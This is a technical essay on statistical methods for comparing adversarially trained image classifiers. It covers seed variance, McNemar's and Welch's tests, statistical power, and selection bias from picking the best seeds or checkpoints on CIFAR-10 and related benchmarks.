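The seven methods of Madaan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 had a pooled standard deviation of 0.75 points, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.18, which is entirely above the 0.5-point limit. If they attacked all 10,000 test images and changed only the seed between trials, their networks must have differed in distribution-wise robust accuracy, with a τ of at least 0.56 points at the pooled value, or 0.23 at the bottom of the interval. On SVHN, which has 26,032 test images, the limit is about 0.31 points. The standard deviations there were 1.7 points for TRADES and 2.0 for robust self-training, and even with only three runs each, the confidence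 intervals start at 0.9 and 1.0 points (own calculations).

So Jordan's result does not hold for every adversarial training recipe. Test-set noise alone could explain the smaller spreads, between 0.16 and 0.39 points, so the limit doesn't settle the question for them.

The certified robustness results in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* vary far more than test-set noise can explain. With 100 images per network, that noise can cause a standard deviation of at most about 5 points, and the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 28.9. At most 3% of their variance came from the choice of images (own calculation). Le and Cao doubted that Jordan's finding extends to certified robustness and concluded that adding test images would probably not reduce the variance, and for MNIST they are right.

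The results for their frost-detection networks are less clear. The correlation between the two halves of the test images was 0.83 at the smallest budget and between 0.31 and 0.73 at the other five. With only ten networks, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 (own calculation), so that value alone can't rule out independent errors. These networks had ordinary training, so they are weak evidence about PGD adversarial training.

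### Reasons for doubt about adversarial training

Adversarial training with early stopping resembles the settings in which Jordan found real differences between runs. Researchers stop early because robust accuracy declines late in training. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) reports 54.17% under PGD-100 at the best epoch and 47.08% at the last. The selected network has not trained to convergence, and Jordan's errors became independent only as training approached convergence. The comparison is loose, though, because Jordan's clearly dependent errors came from networks trained for only a few epochs, while a robust network has often trained for many by its best checkpoint.

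The other feature is poor generalisation. Adversarially trained networks do much better under attack on their training images than on new ones. In an experiment by Jordan that bears on this indirectly, networks trained without data augmentation and networks trained on a fifth of the data both reached about 87.5% clean accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times larger without augmentation. Seed variance therefore depends on more than accuracy. Jordan did not report how much of the extra variance came from real differences between networks.

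Jordan's explanation for the size of the variance also doesn't carry over directly to robust accuracy. It relies on calibration across runs. For example, among the images that 30 to 40% of networks label as cats, 30 to 40% really are cats. For tasks with two classes, calibration implies that the seed variance on a test set of n images is about the error rate divided by 2n. But an attacker who knows the correct label pushes each prediction away from it, so there is little reason to expect calibration under attack. Errors could still be independent, but the seed variance would have to be measured rather than predicted from the error rate.

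### What is known about disagreement between robust networks

The share of discordant images would largely show how much seed variance is test-set noise, but published measurements address related questions instead. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared networks trained with several limits on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, measuring how often two networks gave the same label to an unaltered image. Agreement fell as the limit rose, which contradicts the idea that robust networks converge to one solution.

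Part of this fall is expected, because networks with larger training budgets have lower clean accuracy and so can disagree more often. The pairs also included different architectures, and the study did not measure agreement under attack. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of robust ImageNet networks and trained only the new layer, agreement rose above that of the original networks. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise in the last layer.

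*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports results for eight ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differ only in the seed, each with about 62% robust accuracy. It tests a defence that picks one of the eight at random for every prediction, so the attacker has to choose a single perturbation without knowing which network will face it. The defence raised robust accuracy by less than three points over a single network, so one perturbation usually works against most of the networks that are vulnerable on an image. The small gain doesn't show how often the networks are vulnerable on different images. If half of them fail on an image and the same perturbation fools all of that half, the defence gains nothing on that image, even though the image is as discordant as possible.

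*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured how large a perturbation was needed to fool ordinary and robust MNIST networks, with five seeds of each. This distance varied less across seeds for a given image than across images for a given seed. The result is some evidence for the estimate that the image part of the binomial variance is the larger one, though MNIST is a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10.

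Clean accuracy can also hide differences that an attack would expose. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on two CIFAR-10 classes and compared the gap between each network's two output scores, a measure of how decisively it chooses. Two networks with similar accuracy and predictions could have quite different gaps, and they suggest that the one whose gaps are more often narrow may be easier to attack. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that accuracy under a weak PGD attack ranged over 4.51 points across training choices, almost five times the range of clean accuracy. Those choices included more than the seed.

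### A test that would decide it

Jordan's method works for robust accuracy with one change, which is to record whether each image survives the attack instead of whether the network classifies the unaltered image correctly. A researcher would train m networks with one recipe and different seeds, run the same attack on each, and save a table of m rows and 10,000 columns with a 1 for each correct result and a 0 for each failure. The table then supports two checks:

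1. **Split halves.** Divide the test images at random into two sets of 5,000, with equal numbers from each class, and correlate the robust accuracies of the m networks on the two sets. Independent errors give a correlation near zero. If real differences between runs caused half of the seed variance, the correlation would be about 0.33 (own calculation).
2. **Excess variance.** Count the share d of discordant images, averaged over all pairs of runs. Independent errors predict a seed variance of d/(2n), and any excess is an estimate of τ². For d = 10.6%, the predicted spread is 0.23 points. If the ten baseline networks of Gowal and colleagues turned out to have a d of 5%, independence would explain only 0.16 points, and τ would be about 0.17 (own calculations).

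The excess-variance check needs fewer runs, but ten are too few for a firm answer. With ten runs, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting real differences only if they cause about two-thirds of the seed variance. With 50 runs, a share of about 40% is enough (own calculations). Jordan's τ² was 5% of the variance, and detecting a share that small takes thousands of networks.

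Training takes most of the compute, and it is already done in papers that report repeated runs. Saving the results for each image takes 10,000 bits per network, or a little over a kilobyte. If papers included these per-image results along with their means and standard deviations, readers could pool runs of the same recipe and estimate τ without training any networks.

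## Comparing two models and comparing two methods

Researchers can compare two networks more precisely with per-image results than with accuracies alone. To compare two training methods, they also need several training runs of each.

### Two trained models on the same images

Take the two networks from the invented table in the first section, with A at 50.0% and B at 51.0%, and suppose that their results under attack on the 10,000 test images break down like this:

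| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 4,550 | 450 |
| **A wrong** | 550 | 4,450 |

The networks get the same result on 9,000 images, so the one-point gain comes entirely from the 1,000 discordant images, which one network gets right and the other gets wrong. B is right on 550 of these and A on 450.

Give each image a score of +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average score. A squared score is 1 on discordant images and 0 elsewhere, so the variance of a single score is the discordant share minus the squared gain. If B alone is right on b images and A alone on a images, the standard error of the gain is

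$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p_B - \hat p_A) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(a+b) - \frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, the paired standard error is √999/10,000, or 0.32 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points. The formula for separate test sets gives a standard error of 0.71 points and an interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points (own calculations). Only the paired interval excludes zero, so pairing makes the gain clear without extra images.

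McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the same two counts. If the networks have equal distribution-wise accuracy, each discordant image is equally likely to favour either one. The count b then behaves like the number of heads in a+b tosses of a fair coin, with mean (a+b)/2 and variance (a+b)/4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

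$$z = \frac{b - (a+b)/2}{\sqrt{(a+b)/4}} = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

The square of z approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example, z is 100/√1,000 = 3.16, and the p-value is about 0.002 (own calculation). Many implementations first subtract 1 from the difference between the counts, because counts are whole numbers and the chi-square distribution is continuous. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes this correction, which makes little difference with 1,000 discordant images.

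The approximation is poor when there are few discordant images, but the exact binomial probabilities are then easy to compute. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses them when there are fewer than 25 discordant images. The best two ImageNet networks on RobustBench differ by six of 5,000 images. If those six were the only discordant images, the exact p-value would be 0.03. With one more discordant image in each direction, a split of seven to one, it would be 0.07 (own calculations). The ranking is therefore statistically significant only if the two networks agree on all of the other 4,994 images.

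The more often two networks disagree, the larger the gain must be to reach significance. The table gives the smallest gain that is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test on 10,000 images (own calculations).

| Discordant images | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 points |
| 500 | 0.44 points |
| 1,000 | 0.62 points |
| 2,000 | 0.88 points |
| 5,000 | 1.39 points |

Two networks near 50% accuracy with unrelated errors would disagree on about 5,000 images. Pairing would not lower the threshold for them, so it would be 1.4 points, as with separate test sets.

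### From two models to two methods

McNemar's test on A and B shows that B is the better network, but not that B's training method is better, because two runs of a single method also differ. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.23 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.23 × √2 = 0.33 points. Two runs of one method will then differ by more than 0.64 points about one time in twenty, and by a point or more about one time in 500. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.6 points, nearly one pair in four will differ by a point or more (own calculations).

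*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) describes the same problem in language processing. One run of method A might be significantly better than one run of method B but worse than B's other runs.

McNemar's test accounts for some of the seed's effect. If runs have independent errors, in the sense of Jordan's study, seed variation produces discordant images, which widen the standard error by the right amount. The test then finds a significant difference between two runs of one method only 5% of the time. This rate rises if the runs' true accuracies differ. With a spread of 0.6 points and 1,000 discordant images, it would be 47% (own calculation). Most of these findings would be correct about the two networks but useless as evidence about methods.

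Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, measured how often five tests found a difference between learning algorithms when none existed. He concluded that researchers should never use the ordinary test for a difference of two proportions, which ignores that both classifiers are tested on the same examples. For algorithms that a researcher can run only once, he found that only McNemar's test had an acceptable false-alarm rate. Using McNemar's test on single runs is reasonable when training adds little variation. In adversarial training, some measured spreads are too large to be test-set noise, so a single run of each method is a weaker basis for comparing them.

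### Several runs of each method

Suppose that researchers train each method K times. The runs of A have mean $\bar z_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and the runs of B have $\bar z_B$ and $s_B$. Welch's interval for the gain is

$$(\bar z_B - \bar z_A) \pm t_\nu \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{K}}, \qquad \nu = (K-1)\,\frac{(s_A^2+s_B^2)^2}{s_A^4+s_B^4}$$

Here $t_\nu$ is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. It replaces 1.96 because the standard deviations are estimates. If the standard deviations are equal, ν is 2(K−1), so three runs per method give ν = 4 and a multiplier of 2.78. If one method is much more variable than the other, ν falls towards K−1, and with three runs the multiplier rises towards 4.3.

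Unlike the older version of the t-test, Welch's does not assume that both methods have the same spread. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends Welch's test after comparing it with several alternatives, because it raised fewer false alarms and found real differences about as well. Large differences between seeds have long been a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error.

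The table gives two gains in each pair, assuming both methods have the same spread. The first is the smallest measured gain whose 95% interval excludes zero. The second is the true gain that an experiment of this size would detect 80% of the time (own calculations).

| Runs per method | Spread of 0.23 points | Spread of 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.2 |
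| 10 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.8 |

Gowal and colleagues reported the 0.23-point spread for ten runs, and 0.6 points is typical of the larger spreads on CIFAR-10. Three runs of each method are enough to support a one-point gain at the lower spread, but the higher spread requires five.

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained small CIFAR-10 networks to resist attackers that may change only a few pixels but by any amount, using three seeds per method. Two versions of their single-step method reached 63.0 ± 0.7% and 62.1 ± 0.6% robust accuracy. If the ± is a standard deviation, Welch's interval for the 0.9-point gap runs from −0.6 to 2.4 points, so three runs are too few to tell which version is better. A slower method that uses 20 attack steps reached 65.5 ± 0.7%, which is 2.5 points above the higher-scoring single-step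 version. The interval for that gap runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points (own calculations), which is wide but clearly above zero.

None of this works for methods whose runs sometimes collapse, which need the failure count first.

### The chance of finding a real gain

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a gain of a given size if the gain is real. An experiment with low power usually fails to detect a real gain, and that failure is easy to misread as evidence that the two methods are equally good.

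If a method's true gain equals the first figure in the table, the measured gain will fall below that figure about half the time, and the experiment will miss the improvement. Reliable detection needs a larger gain or more runs. For 80% power, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* recommends about 100 runs per method if the gain is half the standard deviation across runs, about 20 if it equals the standard deviation, and 5 to 10 if it is twice the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, these gains are 0.12, 0.23 and 0.46 points (own calculation).

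*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example of an underpowered experiment that compares two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm. With five seeds each, the tests found no significant difference. With ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant. Five seeds were too few to detect the gain, even though it was more than one standard deviation.

Low power also inflates the gains that researchers report. Suppose the true gain is 0.3 points, the spread is 0.6, and each method has three runs. Only measured gains of about 1.4 points or more will normally reach significance, which is more than four times the true gain (own calculation). Readers who see only the successful comparisons will overestimate how much the methods help.

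### Adding the test images back in

The runs in a Welch comparison normally share one test set, so the interval describes how the average gain on those 10,000 images would vary with new seeds. An interval for the gain on new images would also need a term for test-set sampling error.

Let $e_i$ be method A's per-image error rate under attack, as in the previous section, and let $f_i$ be method B's. On that image the expected gain is $e_i - f_i$. The variance of the measured gain over new seeds and new test images is approximately

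$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_i - f_i)}{n} + \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{K}$$

The first term can't shrink with more runs, but for two similar methods it is already small, because both find the same images hard. Counting discordant images is enough to estimate it. Let $d_{AB}$ be the share of discordant images between a run of A and a run of B, and let $d_{AA}$ and $d_{BB}$ be the shares between two runs of the same method. Then

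$$\mathbb{E}\left[(e_i - f_i)^2\right] = d_{AB} - \frac{d_{AA} + d_{BB}}{2}$$

so image noise matters only to the extent that runs of different methods disagree more than runs of one method do (own derivation). If runs of one method disagree on 10.6% of images and runs of different methods on 12%, the standard error from the images is about 0.12 points. With five runs per method and a spread of 0.23, the seed contributes 0.15 points, and the two together give 0.19 (own calculations). Ignoring the images would make the interval about a fifth too narrow.

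If the methods disagreed on 20% of images, the image term would rise to 0.31 points and dominate the error in the comparison. This could happen when one method uses a different architecture or extra training data. Readers can't tell from means and standard deviations how often the methods disagree.

### Varying more than the seed

These calculations treat the seed as the only thing that changes between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues measured what else changes a result, using five tasks: image classification on CIFAR-10, image segmentation, two sentence-classification tasks, and a prediction task from immunology. For each task they fixed the hyperparameters, then trained 200 times while varying one source of randomness and holding the others fixed. The sources were the sample of data, the augmentation, the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off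 random parts of a network during training.

They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search algorithms. On average, the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance as the initial weights. A researcher who tunes once and then trains with several seeds does not measure this variance.

Fixing a source has an odd effect. It makes each set of runs look more consistent and the average less reliable. Suppose all k runs share one training set and one set of hyperparameters. If that combination happens to suit the method, it helps every run, and averaging can't remove the advantage. With a variance V for a single run and an average correlation ρ between runs, the variance of the mean is

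$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The first term vanishes as k grows, while the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.5, averaging unlimited runs is only as precise as averaging two independent ones (own calculation). The experiments showed a similar limit when only the initial weights varied. Even on the task where this worked best, averaging many runs was no more precise than averaging two full repetitions with fresh data and a fresh hyperparameter search.

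Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was much better, equivalent to 2 to 100 full repetitions depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred full repetitions. Researchers who already train several times can therefore get a better estimate with no extra compute by varying more between runs.

### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose comparing methods by how often one beats the other, rather than by their averages. They pair each run of method A with a run of method B and use the share of pairs that A wins to estimate the probability that a run of A beats a run of B. They then resample the pairs to compute a confidence interval for this probability. A counts as better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition guards against a chance result,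 and the second requires that the advantage might be large enough to matter.

They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements on their tasks. If two methods' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, winning 75% of comparisons requires an average gain of 0.95 standard deviations. That is 0.22 points at a spread of 0.23 and 0.57 points at a spread of 0.6. A one-point gain would win 99.9% of comparisons at the lower spread and 88% at the higher one (own calculations). The probability is easy to understand and useful to someone who can train only once. But it measures gains relative to the noise, so a very stable method can pass with a gain too small to matter.

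They calculate that researchers need 29 runs of each method to recognise one at the 0.75 threshold 95% of the time. An 80% detection rate would need 17 (own calculation from their formula). The criterion is unreliable with very few runs. If there are three pairs and A wins them all, every resample also has three wins, so the interval has no width and A passes. A would win all three pairs one time in eight even if the two methods were equally good (own calculation).

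In simulations that Bouthillier and colleagues based on their five tasks, comparing single runs led to a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs reduced false alarms but missed about 90% of real improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues attribute this to the rule they simulated, which accepted a method only if its average gain exceeded a fixed threshold of about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement. The threshold stayed the same however many runs were averaged. Welch's interval narrows as runs accumulate, so it doesn't have this problem. Bouthillier and colleagues' own criterion led to false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements.

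They also recommend pairing, so that run i of A and run i of B use the same seed and the same data split. Their appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$, but standard deviations do not add, and the correct value is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$. For two spreads of 0.23, this is 0.33 points instead of 0.46, so the appendix overstates how much pairing can help.

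Sharing a data split is worthwhile because a hard split lowers the accuracy of both methods. Sharing a seed probably does very little in adversarial training, since a one-bit change to the starting weights can be enough to make two networks train differently. With few runs, pairing by seed can even make a gain harder to detect. A paired t-test on three pairs has only two degrees of freedom, and if the pairs are uncorrelated, the smallest detectable gain at a spread of 0.23 rises from 0.5 points with an unpaired test to 0.8 points (own calculation).

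### The fixed training set in adversarial training

Papers on adversarial training almost never follow the advice to resample the data. They train on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and test on the same 10,000. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes the models produced by varying only the seed as "a small biased slice" of those a method can yield.

The objection is weaker than Bouthillier's variances suggest. In their experiments, resampling the data changed both the training images and the test images, and the spread was close to what the binomial formula predicts from the number of test images. They conclude that the limited test set explains most of it. Robustness researchers can calculate this test-set sampling error without retraining, and much of it cancels when both methods are tested on the same images. Those variances don't show how much the choice of training images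 alone changes the ranking of two methods.

Their resampling scheme would also be awkward here. It draws 4,000 training images per class with replacement from the 6,000 available, which gives a training set of about 29,000 different images (own calculation). Adversarial training depends heavily on the amount of data, and Gowal and colleagues gained more than seven points from extra images. With the smaller training set, every method would score well below its published figure, and a method designed for little data might rank higher than it should.

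Another option is to pool all 60,000 labelled images and draw a new split into 50,000 and 10,000 for each pair of runs. This keeps the training set at its usual size and varies the test images as well. But two such training sets share about 41,700 images (own calculation), so the results are not independent. Dietterich warned against t-tests on repeated random splits because they have a high rate of false alarms. For algorithms that a researcher can run ten times, Dietterich recommends splitting the data in half five times and training on each half, which measures the effect of the training set directly. On CIFAR-10, each network would then train on only 30,000 images.

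Researchers can defend using a fixed training set if they claim only that method B gives higher robust accuracy than method A when both are trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. Most readers interpret a results table that way. Ignoring variation from hyperparameters is a more serious omission, because hyperparameters can change robust accuracy by several points and authors usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the baseline. Giving both methods the same search budget corrects for this unequal tuning, but running extra seeds does not.

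Bouthillier and colleagues exclude from their framework the case where only finished networks trained by someone else are available. The test data is then the only remaining source of variation, so McNemar's test is the natural tool.

### What the plus-or-minus sign means

Readers can't interpret a number after a ± sign unless they know which statistic it is. If a paper reports 51.0 ± 0.3% for five runs, the spread across runs could be any of the following, and the smallest gain that five runs per method can support depends on which it is (own calculations).

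| If ±0.3 is | Spread across runs | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half the width of a 95% interval for the mean | 0.24 points | 0.35 points |
| A standard deviation | 0.30 points | 0.44 points |
| A variance | 0.55 points | 0.80 points |
| A standard error of the mean | 0.67 points | 0.98 points |

Zhong and colleagues call their ± values variances in a table caption and standard deviations in the text. The text is probably right, since they are discussing how far results fluctuate between seeds. If the caption were right, a value of 0.7 would mean a standard deviation of 0.84 points (own calculation).

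Readers also need the number of runs to judge whether two results differ. Many people check whether the ± ranges overlap. If both results have standard deviation s, the ranges stop overlapping at a gap of 2s. The smallest gap for which Welch's interval excludes zero is 2.3s with three runs, 1.5s with five and 0.9s with ten (own calculations). With three runs, then, ranges that just separate are not enough to show a difference, while with ten runs the results can differ clearly even if the ranges overlap.

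The most important detail of a repeated experiment is what changed between the repeats. Some papers rerun only the attack. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports results such as 58.58 ± 0.01% over four runs of its attack on a fixed, already trained network. This is the right thing to vary for that paper's claim, because the new attack lowers the measured accuracy of four fixed networks by 0.13 to 0.15 points, and a spread of 0.01 shows that the reduction is not attack noise. The same ±0.01 would be misleading as evidence about a training method, because anyone who mistook it for training-seed variance would conclude that four runs can establish a gain of 0.02 points (own calculation).

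Retraining with a new seed usually changes robust accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, so a reported ± of a few hundredths almost always means the researchers repeated only the evaluation.

A sufficient description fits in a table caption, such as "mean and standard deviation over five training runs with different seeds for weights, data order, augmentation and attack starts; same 10,000 test images; one AutoAttack evaluation per network; all runs included". Stating that all runs are included matters because excluding a single failed run can change the mean and the spread considerably.

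Bouthillier and colleagues also suggest that results tables highlight every method whose result is within the significance bounds of the best, instead of only the top figure. If authors publish per-image outcomes for each run, readers can compute the discordant counts for McNemar's test on any two networks and estimate the image term for any two methods, including pairs that the authors never compared.

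### The cost of repeated runs

Whether adversarial training takes too much compute to repeat, which is the usual objection, depends on the dataset and the network. Zhong and colleagues give training times on a single high-end GPU (an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada), and the last column scales these times to two methods with three runs each (own calculation).

| Training | One run | Two methods, three runs each |
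|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single-step | 50–59 minutes | 5–6 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step | about 5½ hours | 33 hours |
| ImageNet-100, single-step | 44–56 hours | 11–14 days |
| ImageNet-100, 20-step | 325–360 hours | 81–90 days |

Repeating training runs is practical for small networks on CIFAR-10, where even ten runs of two 20-step methods take less than five days on one GPU. Standard PGD adversarial training uses ten steps, so it should take roughly half as long there as a 20-step method. Zhong and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 runs but give single figures for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Compute is a fair reason not to repeat the ImageNet-100 runs, because three runs of two 20-step methods would occupy their GPU for almost three months. Researchers with many GPUs can run the repeats in parallel, but the total compute stays the same.

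Evaluation adds to the computing time. AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one robust WideResNet-28-10, so evaluating ten such networks would take almost five days (own calculation). Croce and colleagues note that less robust networks take less time.

Several cheaper measures recover part of the information:

1. **Repeat only the comparison that carries the claim.** A paper may contain dozens of ablations, which test variants of the method one at a time. Repeating the final method and its strongest competitor takes four extra runs for K = 3. The ablations can stay at one run if the authors don't draw conclusions from small gaps. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, compare two ways of labelling images during the attack and get 62.6% and 63.0%, a gap well inside the 0.7-point spread of their three repeated runs.
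2. **Share baselines.** Suppose a group publishes ten runs of a standard baseline, with code and per-image results. Another group that trains its new method three times could then establish a gain of 0.33 points at a spread of 0.23, as good as five new runs of each method. Even one new run could support a gain of 0.55 points (own calculations). Both figures assume that the new method has the same spread as the baseline, and a single run can't check this. The new group also has to use the same training settings, because copied baselines can be off by several points.
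3. **Use a cheaper attack for the repeats.** On networks from ordinary PGD adversarial training, the strongest single attack in AutoAttack often comes close to the full ensemble. Researchers can use it on every run to estimate the spread and run the full ensemble on one network per method. Saving time by testing on fewer images is riskier. If errors are independent, a spread of 0.23 points on 10,000 images becomes 0.73 points on 1,000 (own calculation), and a reader could mistake the extra noise for instability in training.
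4. **Measure the spread on a smaller network.** Three runs of a small network show whether a method sometimes collapses, and roughly how variable it is. The result is only a rough guide to the larger network, since seed variance changes with the training recipe and probably with the architecture too.

When even these are not feasible, authors can still publish the single run with its per-image results and limit the claim to the network they trained. On ImageNet, one group may be able to train only one network, but another group that trains the same method later can add its run to the first.

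## Picking the best seed, checkpoint or leaderboard entry

Training a method several times gives a more reliable average, but also several scores to choose from. The highest score usually overestimates the method's robust accuracy, because the top run probably benefited from chance. The same thing happens when researchers choose among the checkpoints of one run, and when readers look only at the top of a leaderboard.

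### The best of several runs

Suppose that the robust accuracies of k runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The gap between two runs averages 2s/√π, so the better run beats the method's mean by s/√π, or 0.56s, on average. With k runs, the best one beats the mean by $c_k s$ on average, where

$$c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

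Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The factor $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other k−1 runs all score below x. The table gives $c_k$ and converts it to points for two spreads (own calculations).

| Runs | $c_k$ | Spread of 0.23 points | Spread of 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
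| 10 | 1.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

If a paper compares the best of five runs of a new method with one run of an equally good baseline, the new method scores higher five times in six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. Reporting the best of five for both methods removes the bias only if they have the same spread. If the baseline's spread is 0.23 points and the new method's is 0.6, the new method gains 0.43 points from its larger spread alone (own calculations).

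The run with the best test score may also be a better network, which matters to someone who wants to use it. If all of the spread between runs is test-set noise, as it nearly was in Jordan's clean training, that network is no better than the others on new images. If half of the variance comes from real differences between networks, it keeps about half of its lead on new images. The best of five runs with a spread of 0.23 points would then be 0.13 points better than an average run, and its test score would be 0.13 points too high (own calculations).

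### Training two networks and keeping one

Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each hyperparameter setting because adversarial training is noisier than regular training. They kept the network whose best checkpoint scored higher under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images, which were separate from the training and test images. They then evaluated only that network with their stronger attacks on all 10,000 test images.

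An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,024 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points (own calculation). Two runs of one method typically differ by only about 0.33 points, so validation scores this noisy are of little use for picking the better network.

Part of the error cancels, since both networks face the same validation images. If the two networks disagree on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.0 points. Let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation of the true difference between two runs, and $\sigma_N$ the standard error of the measured difference. The probability of keeping the better network is

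$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_D}{\sigma_N}\right)$$

With 0.33 and 1.0 points, the chance of picking the better network is 60%. It would be 55% if the two networks made unrelated errors. Both figures assume that the whole spread of 0.23 points comes from real differences between networks. If it is all test-set noise, neither network is better and picking the higher score is the same as picking at random (own calculations).

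Always choosing the better of two runs would gain 0.13 points on average, while this noisy choice gains about 0.04. For comparing methods, averaging the two test scores would be a better use of the same compute. The average has a standard deviation of 0.16 points, while the selected network's score varies almost as much as a single run's (own calculations).

The rule works better when runs differ more. At a spread of 0.75 points, the pooled value from Madaan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, it would keep the better network 76% of the time (own calculation). It would also catch a collapsed run almost every time, since 1,024 images are enough to detect a drop of tens of points.

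### Why separate images matter

Choosing a network by its validation score does not inflate its test score. Even if a network is chosen because the validation images happened to suit it, that luck does not carry over to the test images, so its test score is a fair estimate of its own accuracy. If Gowal and colleagues had instead kept the network with the higher test score, the published figure would have been 0.13 points too high on average.

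The winning validation score is inflated. If the two networks disagree on 10% of the 1,024 validation images, the higher score is on average about 0.4 points above the midpoint of the two (own calculation). Researchers should therefore never report the validation score used for selection.

Using images outside the test set prevents selection bias only in the choices researchers make with those images. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks and published test accuracies for the settings they tried. Their best networks combine several components that did well, such as larger architectures and averaged weights. If they used the test accuracies to choose that combination, their results still include some selection on the test set. The effect is probably small, because choosing the best of ten equally good settings would add about 0.35 points (own calculation), and their best network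 without extra data beat the earlier record by 3.46 points.

### The best epoch

Choosing the best checkpoint of a run by its test accuracy inflates the result in the same way, but the checkpoints of one run are more alike than separate runs. Suppose that k checkpoints have the same distribution-wise accuracy and that any two of them disagree on a share d of the n test images. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the best score exceeds the average by about

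$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

The table gives this inflation in points for 10,000 test images (own calculations).

| Competing checkpoints | 2% disagreement | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Measurements of d for checkpoints under attack are hard to find, so it is unclear which column applies. If the seed spread of 0.23 points were all test-set noise, the results of two separate runs would differ on 10.6% of images. The results of neighbouring checkpoints from one run probably differ on fewer. Neighbouring checkpoints are also more alike than distant ones, which reduces the effective number of competitors.

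The training schedule also limits how many checkpoints compete. Gowal and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Validation accuracy for their WideResNet-28-10 peaked about 75 minutes into the 90 minutes of training, or around epoch 167 (own calculation), after the last cut. With one checkpoint per epoch, at most 50 could compete after that cut, and the inflation from picking the best one is probably between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

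Rice and colleagues found a gap of 8.2 points in robust accuracy between the best and the last checkpoint. Luck in choosing the best checkpoint could explain only a few tenths of a point, so most of the gap is a real decline that early stopping avoids.

The noise can still favour one method over another. A method that prevents this decline has a long plateau with many nearly equal checkpoints, while the baseline may have a short peak with only a few. If the new method has 50 such checkpoints, the baseline has five, and d is 5%, selection on the test set gives the new method a 0.17-point advantage (own calculation). Selecting by PGD accuracy and then reporting AutoAttack accuracy removes little of this bias if both use the same test images, because a model that classifies an image correctly under PGD usually does so under AutoAttack too.

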